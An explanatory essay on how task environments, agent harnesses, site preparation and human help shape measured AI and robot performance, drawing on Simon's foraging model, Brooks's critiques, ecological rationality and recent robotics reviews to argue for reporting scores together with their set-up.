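# How much of AI competence comes from the task environment, and what this means for forecasts

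## Performance, capability and the surroundings that support them

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system succeeds at a task depends partly on the system and partly on the conditions in which it works. A robot that carries boxes across a flat warehouse floor may get stuck on a gravel drive. A program that writes good software when it has a clear request, tests, and a second try if the first fails may do much worse with a vague request and one attempt. People who buy, regulate or forecast AI mostly see the combined effect of system and conditions in a test score or a demonstration, and have to infer how the same system would perform in other conditions.

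*Performance* is what a system achieved on a given task, in given surroundings, with given help. *Capability* is the range of tasks and surroundings in which the system would succeed with a stated amount of help. We can observe performance directly, but we have to infer capability from it, and the inference is shaky if every performance comes from the same kind of setting. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reflects this by defining capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of test items with similar conditions, rather than as the score on any one named test.

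The *task environment* is everything outside the system that affects its success: the wording of the task, the tools, the feedback, the physical layout, other people. *Environmental structure* means the regularities in it that make success easier. Some are natural, like the hours of daylight, and people arrange others, like road markings and standard forms. Humans lean on such structure too. Herbert Simon, later a founder of AI research, made the point about office workers in 1947. As *Lifeworld Analysis* recounts his argument, organisations do well in spite of their members' limited minds because the division of labour and fixed procedures make each person's decisions good enough. (Simon's better-known illustration is an ant whose winding path owes more to the beach than to the ant.)

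### Models, agents and benchmarks

Much of the recent evidence concerns systems built around a large language *model*, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, stresses that a model on its own has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. A model can output a request to search the web, but other software has to run the search.

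An *agent* is a model together with software, called the *harness*, that lets it act over many steps. The harness sends the model a task, reads the next action from the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats the process until a stopping rule is met. It supplies the prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds checks on the work and recovery from failures to this list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and compares the software to the harness that lets people use a horse's strength.

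*Defining AI Agents* (2026) concludes that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly as a system that works with little or no human oversight. By that standard, a system that needs people to step in repeatedly is hardly an agent, however good the final result looks.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, used to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified is a common one for programming. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the agent receives a problem report from a popular software project, and its solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

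Published scores often carry only the model's name, which can mislead badly. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. This sixfold difference rests on only five tasks, since the model solved one in the first harness and six in the second, and the comparison did not equalise computing power between the two runs. Still, a reader who knows only the model's name cannot tell which score to expect.

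The terms "scaffold" and "harness" are used inconsistently. Many papers use "scaffold" for the harness alone, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) does (GAIA is a benchmark for general-purpose assistants). Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, and "harness" for the part that runs the loop. Gertler and colleagues drop this distinction because a running harness keeps rebuilding those instructions. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that in older machine learning "harness" meant the test suite. The rest of the argument relies on a broad sense of *scaffolding*, which covers the harness, the structure that people arrange in the task environment, and human help.

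### Software, preparation and human help

These supports differ in what they cost and in how easily they travel, so it pays to keep them apart.

Software is the easiest part of the surroundings to overlook. When someone asks a chatbot whether it will rain tomorrow, the model cannot have learned the forecast, because its training ended some time ago. The harness therefore runs a web search and pastes the result into the prompt, and the model writes the reply. Anthropic had to revise its prompts and tests many times before its assistant would search for things like the weather but answer without searching when asked who founded Apple.

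Software can also raise an agent's success rate through retries. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A harness that makes three attempts and can reliably recognise a good one therefore raises the success rate from 75% to about 98% with no change to the model. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, so the same agent's success rate depends on whether success means succeeding in a single attempt, in at least one of three, or in all three.

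Preparation means changing the task or the place before the work starts. The dishwasher is a household example. Washing up at a sink takes eyes, hands and some judgement about what is still dirty. Engineers avoided the need for those abilities by building a watertight box with racks that hold the plates still, so that a very simple mechanism is enough. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this enveloping, after "envelope", the roboticists' word for the space a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) argued that people had been doing this to the wider world for decades without quite noticing. *Quantifying Natural and Artificial Intelligence in Robots and Natural Systems* (2014) turns the same example into a formal statement. If C(α, E) is the measured intelligence of an agent α in an environment E, there is some other environment E′ in which the measure comes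 out differently, as it does for the dishwasher, which has no measurable intelligence outside its box.

Some robots rely on human help while they work. The small robots that deliver restaurant meals need at least three people for every delivery, although they look as if they work alone. Someone puts the food in, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator stands by to take over when the robot gets into trouble. This count comes from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a July 2026 post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory.

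Harnesses, site preparation and human help differ in what they cost. Copying a harness to another machine costs almost nothing, though running it uses computing power. Preparation is a new expense at each site, but it then serves every job done there. Human help costs money for as long as the system runs, and the cost rises with the number of difficulties. Two systems with the same success rate can therefore have very different prospects of spreading.

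The harness is plainly part of the system for a company that buys a finished product, but part of the surroundings for a researcher who asks what a model adds. Gertler and colleagues define the harness to exclude both the model's trained weights and the thing the agent works on, such as the program it edits. But they concede that the line between model and harness blurs, because developers now train models with particular harnesses. No fact settles whether the harness belongs to the system or its surroundings, so it is sensible to name both the model and the harness when reporting a score.

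### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems, A and B, read invoices and enter the amounts into a company's accounts. In the test, every invoice uses the same template, and a clerk has already removed the unreadable ones. Both systems get 90% right. The company then tries them on all its incoming invoices, including some with handwriting, foreign formats or coffee stains, and A gets 30% right while B gets 80%.

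The first test could not have revealed this. Ten thousand more invoices on the template would have narrowed the uncertainty around 90% but left A and B level, because the missing information is about a different setting.

How much the difference matters depends on where the systems will work. If a share *p* of a company's invoices use the template, A's expected success rate is 30% + 60% × *p*, and B's is 80% + 10% × *p*:

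| Share of invoices on the template | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 60% | 85% |
| None | 30% | 80% |

A forecaster who knows only the test result will naturally predict 90% for every row. For companies with no template, that forecast is 10 points too high for B, which is tolerable, and 60 points too high for A. The forecaster needs the number from the unprepared setting.

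The same template accounts for 60 of A's 90 points but only 10 of B's, so the environment does not contribute a fixed amount of success that can be subtracted from any system's score. We can measure how much a particular system gains from a particular kind of support. But there is no baseline with no support at all, because a language model without a harness cannot enter anything into anybody's accounts.

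### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks has warned against this kind of mistaken inference for more than a decade. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) gave the example of chess programs, which beat every human player but could not explain to a pupil why a move was good. Brooks (2017) discussed the error more fully as the third of *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*.

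People constantly judge what others can do from small samples, and they mostly get it right. A stranger who gives sensible directions in a foreign city can probably explain the bus fares as well. Someone who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, and whether a three-month-old baby could join in. The image-labelling software of 2017 produced the same caption but could answer neither question. Brooks argued that it is a mistake to credit a machine that has performed a task with the general competence of a person who can perform it, because "human style generalizations just do not apply."

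Today's models easily answer all the questions in Brooks's Frisbee example, and their range is far wider than that of anything he was describing, so the essay is no guide to how narrow current systems are. His point about inference holds up better. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged": the systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. The weaknesses may change with each generation of models, but as long as a competent person would not share them, success at a hard task is poor evidence of success at an easier one.

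In the "Capabilities and Competences" section of *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) observes that children of three or four can enter a house for the first time, manage the stairs, and soon open doors with unfamiliar handles. Humanoid robots dance and turn somersaults in videos, but on hard surfaces, where a towel on the floor would be a hazard, and after their developers have used reinforcement learning (automated trial and error) to perfect the routine for those exact floors and walls. By July, Brooks, who founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, was complaining that the "homes" in robot demonstrations were film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them.

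This warning differs somewhat from the one in 2017. The Frisbee example is about generalizing from one task to others, and the somersaults are about generalizing from one place to others. A claim about capability involves both, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Brooks makes a good case for demanding the second number in the invoice example, but he does not provide it for humanoid robots. He argues from demonstrations he has watched, and reports no success rates for the same robot on a rehearsed floor and an unfamiliar one. His current company also sells a rival kind of robot.

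### Too much credit and too little

Brooks worries about mistakenly crediting a system with what its surroundings did. This happens easily when the help is so ordinary that nobody counts it. Brooks gives the example of image search. The search engine shows several pictures, the user picks the right one, and the software gets the credit for finding it. If the engine had to return a single picture, the same software would look much worse.

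The opposite error is to underrate a system because it was tested with poor support. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research using its code. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results depended on chance and so could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

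Anthropic reports all the changes together, so readers can't tell how much of that 53-point rise came from the harness. Part of the rise came from fixing a grader that had marked acceptable answers wrong, which didn't change the agent's performance. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the higher figure. But anyone can check whether a grader rejects a correctly rounded number, and a forecaster who had taken the 42% at face value would have badly underestimated the model.

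Small faults in wording can do similar damage. METR, which evaluates AI agents, found that the instructions for some of its tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grading required exceeding it, so models that followed the instructions lost marks. In another benchmark, a task might call for a script without specifying where to save it, even though the grader checked only one folder. Anthropic now considers a task probably broken if a leading model scores zero over many attempts.

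A single benchmark score can contain errors in both directions. Task descriptions tidier than any real client would write may raise an agent's score, while a clumsy harness may lower it. Subtracting a standard percentage from every score is therefore not a reliable correction, because without examining the set-up one cannot tell whether the score should go down or up.

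## How structure in the world can replace computation in the agent

Judging whether a set-up has helped or hindered a system requires some understanding of how an agent's surroundings can reduce the work it has to do. Most of the theory on this comes from psychology and economics, and its best-known example is an ant.

### The ant and the scissors

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), Simon describes an ant making its way home across a beach. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and stops to meet another ant. A friend who saw only a sketch of its irregular path might mistake it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope, or for the course of a student's search for a geometry proof. The ant knows only roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle when it gets there, so the complexity of its path comes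 from the beach.

Simon meant this as a testable hypothesis. Researchers could give an artificial ant a few simple rules, such as taking steep slopes obliquely and detouring round anything it can't cross, and see whether it behaves like the real one on that beach or a similar one. The difficulty is that many different sets of rules would produce nearly the same path round the same pebbles. Simon remarks that another small creature living there might well follow a very similar route. If so, we can learn much more from the path about the beach than about the creature that walked it.

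Simon then replaced "ant" with "man", claiming that a thinking person is also a fairly simple system whose behaviour looks complicated because the world is complicated. People hold a great deal of information in memory, but Simon chose to count it as part of the environment to which they adapt. This makes the claim much easier to accept, because only a few fixed limits and processes are left to count as part of the person.

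By the same reasoning, nearly everything a language model has learned from its training text would belong to the environment. That may suit a theory of thinking, but it is a poor way to judge what a system can do, because the system keeps what it has learned when its environment changes. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski 2016) suggests a more useful distinction in its discussion of Simon's method, which is that the inner architecture helps to explain behaviour in any environment because it stays the same across all of them. By that test, a model's weights belong to the system, as does a harness that it keeps from one job to the next, while the markings on a warehouse floor belong to the environment.

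Researchers have never agreed on where the line runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's warning from 1955 that part of the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. An animal's top speed, for instance, is a fact it has to work around, much like a hill. One later theory counts limits on memory as environmental constraints, while another counts them as the organism's own adaptation to its surroundings. (*Bounded rationality* is Simon's term for decision-making by agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power.)

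In 1990 Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". We can't explain the behaviour by examining only one of them. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, and a quantitative model helps with that.

### A foraging animal

Simon had published such a model in 1956, in a paper on rational choice and the structure of the environment. An animal that needs only food lives in a world that branches like a maze. A proportion *p* of the branch points, chosen at random, have food. An average of *d* paths lead on from each point. The animal can see *v* moves ahead, and it can make *H* moves between meals before it starves. It goes to food if it sees any and otherwise takes any path.

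Simon also turned the maze into fiction. In *A Short Story by Herbert Simon*, which the Australian blog Club Troppo posted in 2020, a man called Hugo lives among rooms with glass doors, through which he can see five or six doors ahead. When he is hungry, he looks through each exit for food. If he sees none, he walks through one of them and looks again. He usually spots a table within an hour or two, and his poor mathematical education doesn't hinder him.

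The chance of starving is easy to work out. Each move brings a new row of branch points into view at the edge of the animal's sight, and there are about *d*^*v* of them. The probability that none of these has food is (1 − *p*)^(*d*^*v*). Since the animal needs *v* moves to walk to any food it spots there, it has *H* − *v* moves left for searching. It starves if none of those moves brings food into view, and the chance of that is about

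(1 − *p*)^(*d*^*v* · (*H* − *v*)).

If *p* = 1/10,000, *d* = 10, *v* = 3 and *H* − *v* = 100, each move reveals 1,000 new points. A hundred moves then reveal 100,000 points, about ten of which will have food. The chance of starving before the next meal is about 0.005%, so the animal has a 96% chance of reaching a thousand meals in a row.

The ideal decision-maker of economic theory would compare every possible route before setting out, which means comparing 10^100 routes if there are ten paths at each of 100 branch points. Simon's animal doesn't compare routes at all. It *satisfices*, Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough, and this works because its world has enough food.

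With less food or shorter sight the picture changes quickly. The table gives the chance of starving before the next meal, always with ten paths at each point and 100 moves for searching:

| Moves of sight | Food at one point in 10,000 | Food at one point in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | practically zero | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% |

Losing nine tenths of the food harms the animal as much as seeing one move less far ahead. The risk of starving depends on the expected number of meals that come into view, *p* · *d*^*v* · (*H* − *v*). Either loss cuts that number from ten to one, which raises the risk from 0.005% to 37% and leaves about a 1% chance of surviving ten searches in a row. Bigger reserves compensate poorly for shorter sight, since the animal would need enough for 1,000 moves of searching instead of 100 to make up for one lost move of sight.

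Suppose a biologist finds two populations that both starve at a rate of 0.005% per meal. One sees three moves ahead and lives in a richer world, and the other sees four moves ahead and lives in a poorer one. To tell them apart, the biologist has to put both in the poorer world, where the population that sees three moves ahead dies out and the other survives. In the richer world, both do so well that no realistic census could separate them. An easy environment hides differences in ability, as the invoice template did for systems A and B.

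The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each move reveals points the animal has never seen, which is true in an endlessly branching maze but not on open ground, where a wandering animal often doubles back. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, finds that search is more efficient when movement is fairly direct, as this suggests, and that vision matters when resources are rare. The model also assumes that food is scattered at random. If food grew along streams, an animal that followed them would find more of it than its eyesight alone could explain, and the formula doesn't account for this.

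### When simple rules beat complex ones

Strategies like following the streams interest researchers on *ecological rationality*, the view that a decision method is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment where someone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two birds. Where many insects are on the plants and few are in flight, a bird that picks them off the leaves does better than one that hunts in the air, but the reverse might be true elsewhere.

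Much of this research is about *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. It is natural to assume that such rules save effort at the price of accuracy. But ignoring information can also make predictions more accurate, and statisticians explain this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

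*Bias* is how far off a method's predictions are on average. *Variance* is how much the predictions change depending on which data the method learned from, and *noise* is whatever no method could predict. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the extreme example of a person who always predicts 7 because it is their lucky number. These predictions have zero variance and a very large bias.

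Suppose a chain of cafés opens a new branch and wants to predict its daily number of customers. The branch's true average is 20 away from the chain's average, and daily numbers vary with a standard deviation of 60. The chain could ignore the branch's own data and predict the chain's average. Leaving out the daily noise, the squared error is 20² = 400, however long the branch has been open. Or it could average the branch's first *n* days. That estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, 60²/*n* = 3,600/*n*. This is 900 after four days, which is worse than using the chain's average. The two methods have equal error after nine days, and after 36 days the branch's own average is much better, with an error of 100.

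If a new metro station opens next door, the old customer counts may become worthless, and the careful method would then have to start over. The chain's average may also be further off than before, so the lazy method isn't guaranteed to do better, but it depends less on the old counts. This is why simple rules tend to look best when data are scarce or conditions keep changing.

The effect also appears in real data. A 1999 study by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared simple rules with linear regression on 20 data sets. Each method had to predict which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. Regression weighs all the clues. A rule called take-the-best goes through the clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. On the data used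 to fit both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%.

Three percentage points is a small margin, and it does not show that simple rules are generally better. The encyclopedia also reports a later comparison by Lichtenberg and Simsek, who found that no simple linear model predicted well on all the common benchmark data sets, although almost every data set had some simple model that worked well. So performance depends a good deal on having the right rule for the environment, and something has to supply that rule.

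In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes proposed predicting whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of 30 happy couples, only two fought more than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did, so the rule sorted 40 of 42 couples correctly. A clerk who applied it would look like an expert on marriage, but Dawes had already chosen which two things to count and knew which of them was the bad sign. Dawes noted that a person always chooses the variables in statistical models. The simple method looks clever because of somebody's earlier thinking, which is easy to miss because it happened long before the test.

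The argument from bias and variance also has a technical limit, because the two simply add together only when the measure is squared error. Under pass-or-fail grading, where a near miss counts the same as a wild one, they combine by multiplication. Many AI benchmarks are graded this way, so the café arithmetic doesn't apply to them directly.

Bullock and Todd's *Made to Measure* illustrates a more practical consequence of ecological rationality for testing. Students with two job offers ask a professor which university to choose. Across all possible pairs of universities, one professor gives the right answer 80% of the time and a colleague 70%. Students may still be right to prefer the colleague if the first professor's mistakes fall on the pairs that come up most often or matter most.

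Suppose a fifth of the possible pairs account for 80% of the questions students actually ask, and the better-informed professor is wrong about exactly those pairs. That professor is right for only 20% of the students who come by. If the colleague's mistakes are all spread among the rarer pairs, the colleague is right for 92.5%. A test with one question on every pair would rank the two in the wrong order. Bullock and Todd conclude that the test problems must be a representative sample, an idea they take from the psychologist Egon Brunswik.

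### The stable-world principle

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and leading advocate of heuristics, says in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World* that algorithms are excellent at well-defined games like chess and Go, where nothing changes, and in other stable situations. He calls this the *stable-world principle*. A system that learns from past cases will do well on new ones if they follow the same pattern, but no amount of data can contain a pattern that didn't exist when the data was collected.

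Gigerenzer also claims that where the world isn't stable enough, people will have to make it so. On the website of the AI company Fractal, Gigerenzer expects cars that drive themselves within restricted areas, and says they require "a stable environment and humans that are more predictable". This might lead to a ban on human drivers. Gigerenzer wants people to adapt but also to stay in charge. *From the Page* (Gigerenzer, 2025), an excerpt from the book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, criticises a "technological paternalism" in which companies and governments record where people are and what they are doing, minute by minute.

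Language models don't fit either claim easily. People ask chatbots about anything, in misspelled half-sentences, with no fixed rules about what may come next and no defined way to win. This is very unlike chess, yet the models handle it well without anyone having to standardise English first.

The show notes of another Gigerenzer interview, on El Podcast, list translation next to chess as a place where AI works. But translation isn't well defined in the way chess is, since a sentence has many acceptable translations and no rule determines which is best. Chess has both closed rules and lasting regularities, and the stable-world principle conflates the two. Conversation lacks closed rules but has many lasting regularities, because grammar, word meanings and most facts about the world change slowly compared with the time between a model's training and its use.

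So language models are evidence against the version of the principle that requires well-defined tasks, but not against the version about lasting patterns. Searching the web for tomorrow's weather also fits the second version, because the agent relies on a stable procedure instead of a fact that keeps changing.

If defenders of the principle call a domain stable whenever AI succeeds in it, the principle can never be wrong, so they would have to measure stability first. They could take a large set of questions, check how often the right answers changed over the past five years, and then see whether models without web search do worse on questions whose answers changed more often. With search switched on, much of the difference should disappear.

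The blogger performativebafflement, in *human relevances last gasp*, is much less charitable about Gigerenzer's 2022 book. The blogger says it never mentions GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E and shows an unjustified disdain for algorithms in general. The blogger expects people who take vague questions about careers and relationships to GPT-4, a 2023 model, to end up significantly better off. The complaint that a 2022 book omits GPT-3 and DALL-E is fair. The blogger gives no data for the forecast, which would take years to check.

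The claim that people must make the world more predictable is also too strong. The developers of language models instead trained their systems on messy text as they found it, and were lucky that people had spent decades putting it online for other reasons. Preparing the world is therefore one way to get a machine to succeed, and whether people do it depends on what it costs compared with building a better machine.

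### Rebuilding the surroundings

People arrange their surroundings so that they have to think less. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Philip Agre and Ian Horswill (1997) describe how this works in kitchens, shops and hospitals, and formalise part of it mathematically. They use *lifeworld* to mean an environment described in terms of the customs that people maintain in it. Shoppers don't need to remember where a particular shop keeps its butter, for example, because shops customarily have a dairy section that can be recognised from a distance.

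Their main demonstration is a program called Toast, which plays a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. Customers order omelettes, pancakes and toast, and the program prepares several dishes at once, buttering the toast while the omelette cooks. At every tick of the clock, Toast picks something that is already cooking, looks up the next step in a table, and performs it if the tools are clean. If a tool is dirty, it washes that instead. Toast can look like a skilful planner without storing a plan or remembering anything, because the state of the food shows what to do next.

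An egg for scrambling goes from unbroken to broken to beaten to cooked, with only one possible action at each stage. Ten such eggs have 4^10 joint states, so a table with a separate instruction for each state would have about a million rows. Toast needs only four rows because in the kitchen it can advance one egg without disturbing the others. Agre and Horswill state more generally that if an agent can work on each part of a task without changing the other parts, then rules that solve the parts combine into a rule that solves the whole.

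The eggs do need the same pans and whisks, but this causes little trouble as long as the tools are easy to clean and the kitchen has enough of them. Agre and Horswill point out that people run into real scheduling problems when they cook for more guests than their kitchen is equipped for.

A lifeworld can also let an agent act on a much simpler description of the world than the full truth. Nobody in a hospital can see germs. Staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is in its paper wrapper and as dirty if it is in the bin, and this works as long as the simple description stays correct after everything they do. In symbols, the condition is

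π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′)),

where π turns the full state of the world s′ into the simple description, a′ is an action in the full world, and a is its counterpart in the simple one. Acting first and then simplifying has to give the same result as simplifying first and then acting.

If someone breaks the custom and puts a used depressor back in a wrapper, the next nurse may infect a patient while following the rule perfectly, and nothing will look wrong at the time. An agent that relies on a convention usually can't tell when it has lapsed, because the convention was useful precisely in that it saved the agent from checking.

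Maintaining the convention also costs money all the time. Agre and Horswill observe that hospital workers would keep washing their hands and disinfecting the bathrooms even if the hospital temporarily had no patients. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995) call some upkeep of this kind *stabilization*. For example, people restock the pantry and put things back where they belong so that they find their materials in familiar situations. A driver who keeps fresh batteries in the torch and always returns it to the car doesn't have to plan for a breakdown at night.

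When judging an agent, it matters who keeps its environment in order. A robot that puts its own tools back can keep working in a room by itself. If a night cleaner puts them back, the robot may have the same success rate, but only while the cleaner keeps doing so.

Enveloping, in Floridi's sense, goes further than tidying up. A dishwasher has its box and racks, but the household also adapts to the machine. People buy crockery that survives the heat, scrape off leftovers, load the racks, and wash the wooden spoons and the biggest pan by hand. A measured success rate for the dishwasher would leave out those spoons and that pan, so it would be accurate for the dishes people put in but useless as an estimate for a machine that had to wash everything in the sink.

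### Taking the structure away

All this theory makes a clear prediction: an agent that relies on some structure will fail more often when the structure goes. Give Toast eggs that it could either beat or fry, and the table no longer yields a single next step. The prediction is also specific. Repainting the kitchen should make no difference to Toast, while a shortage of washing-up water should stop it. An experimenter who removes the wrong piece of structure will see no drop and may wrongly conclude that the system manages without help. (Dependence on structure is no mark of machines in particular, since people have it too.)

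The size of the drop is harder to predict. In Simon's model, losing nine tenths of the food barely raises the risk of starving for an animal that sees four moves ahead, but raises it by 37 percentage points for one that sees three moves ahead and by 53 for one that sees two. Even in this model, which has one formula and four quantities, one can't predict the damage without knowing how far the animal can see, and nobody has such a formula for an AI agent.

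Better ability also doesn't always mean less dependence on structure. Agre and Horswill stress that agents with different senses and skills face different task environments in the same room. Labels on the cupboards, for example, are very useful, but only to a cook who can read. Similarly, a program's documentation may help a strong model more than a weak one, because the strong model can use it. Structure can therefore substitute for ability in some cases and multiply its effect in others, and we can't predict which from the theory alone.

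A capable agent may also compensate for the lost structure. If a shop moves the butter, a customer can search the aisles and still come home with it, but twenty minutes later. A test that recorded only success would show no effect. Tests of what a system can do without structure should therefore record the time, computing power and human help it used, as well as whether it succeeded.

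## Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

For sixty years, robot makers have been removing structure from their machines' surroundings, though slowly and without much experimental design. They began with workplaces that engineers had built around the robot, and only recently moved on to unprepared rooms. Their record is a useful check on the theory because a robot's supports are mostly physical objects, such as clamps and fences, which are easy to identify.

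### Fixed arms and marked floors

The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. Its inventor, George Devol, had patented it under the title "Programmed Article Transfer". A scripted arm moves through a stored list of positions and opens or closes its gripper at set points. Engineers bolt the arm to the floor and use a *jig*, a frame that holds every part in exactly the same place. The arm can then weld the right spot without a camera, but it will go through the same motions even if no one has loaded the part.

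About 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2024. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) say that the large majority of deployed industrial robots still follow scripts or a human operator's commands. One of their examples is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

Such an arm doesn't need to detect people because a fence keeps them away. In 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of one of the retrieval robot's one-ton carts struck and killed him. It was the first known death caused by a robot. The system depended on people staying out of the racks, but by one account Williams went in because the robot was giving wrong stock readings.

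Warehouse robots move around, so a jig can't do all the work. Kiva Systems, a company founded in 2003 and later bought by Amazon, solved this by redesigning the warehouse, and its founders described the result in Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*. Workers used to walk miles a day between the shelves. Kiva's robots instead drive under a shelf, lift it, and carry it to a worker, who takes out the item. Robohub's *Meet the drone that already delivers your packages* lists mobile shelves, a grid of coded floor markers, and packing stations with scales and lasers among the system's main parts. Each arrangement removes a problem that the robot would otherwise have to solve:

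| Arrangement | What the robot no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Coded markers on the floor | Work out its position from the look of the room |
| Flat floor and a stored map | Judge which ground it can cross |
| Standard mobile shelves | Recognise and grip thousands of different goods |
| No people among the shelves | Predict where pedestrians will walk |
| A worker at the packing station | Pick the right item off the shelf |

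Suppose a robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled. After 200 metres it is two metres off and may lift the wrong shelf. If it corrects the estimate at a marker every metre, the error never exceeds a centimetre. Kiva's robots also have maps of the warehouse and software that finds direct routes, according to the company's chief scientist, Peter Wurman, in Scientific American. With no pedestrians about, the company controls everything that moves, so planning is mostly a matter of scheduling known movements rather than reacting to unpredictable ones.

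Coordinating hundreds of vehicles so they don't block each other on the floor remains hard, but computers are good at that kind of problem. A person still grips the unfamiliar objects.

### Autonomous robots in early 2026

Rivière and Denain's review, published in February 2026, covers robots that sense their surroundings and act without human control. It leaves out scripted machines and *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely. The authors picked 14 tasks and judged each on reliability, speed compared with a human, cost, and *transfer*, meaning whether a robot copes with places and objects that were not in its training. They then placed each task on a five-level scale:

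| Level | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking varied items | | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
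| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |

For each task, they generally rated the robot that did it best, so the table describes a whole industry, and no single robot comes close to covering all the tasks. The top two rows include all three navigation tasks and no household tasks.

Preparation explains some of this. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles books and bags of sweets, works in a zone without people and requests help when it can't manage an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes on its own, but only after an employee has brought it to the right spot. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable.

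Robots commercially inspect pipes 50 metres under the sea, where nobody has prepared the environment for them. Rivière and Denain argue that this works because navigation tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Open water naturally leaves plenty of room for error, while a warehouse does so because someone paid for wide aisles and standard shelves. A theory based only on arranged structure would therefore make wrong predictions about underwater robots.

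The tasks also differ in difficulty, so the table can't show how much of a robot's success comes from its surroundings. Laundry allows a slightly closer comparison. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The company Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items like jeans. DYNA's clients supply simple, uniform items, while a family's laundry is more varied.

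Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck and advise readers not to assume it unless a company has explicitly shown it. They found transfer in laundry and bedroom tidying, but hardly any in the other household tasks. They worry less about speed. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that takes half an hour to fold laundry still saves its owner time.

Some of these figures are already out of date. The review's evidence on package sorting was an hour-long video from June 2025, in which a humanoid robot made by Figure worked about four times slower than an average worker. In May 2026, Figure streamed its robots sorting packages for roughly 81 hours. New Market Pitch's *How's Figure AI doing these days?*, citing Business Insider, reports that in a ten-hour race the robot lost to a human intern by only 192 packages, out of about 13,000. Figure's robots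 had become much faster in about eleven months, but they were still doing one task at one station, and the work hadn't become any harder.

### Humanoids at a single station

Chinese factories have taken the same approach. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a July report from the state news agency, describes robots from the company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. This is difficult because cloth deforms if the robot grips too hard and slips if it grips too gently. Aitu says its robots succeed 97% of the time with one product category and one type of fabric. It estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

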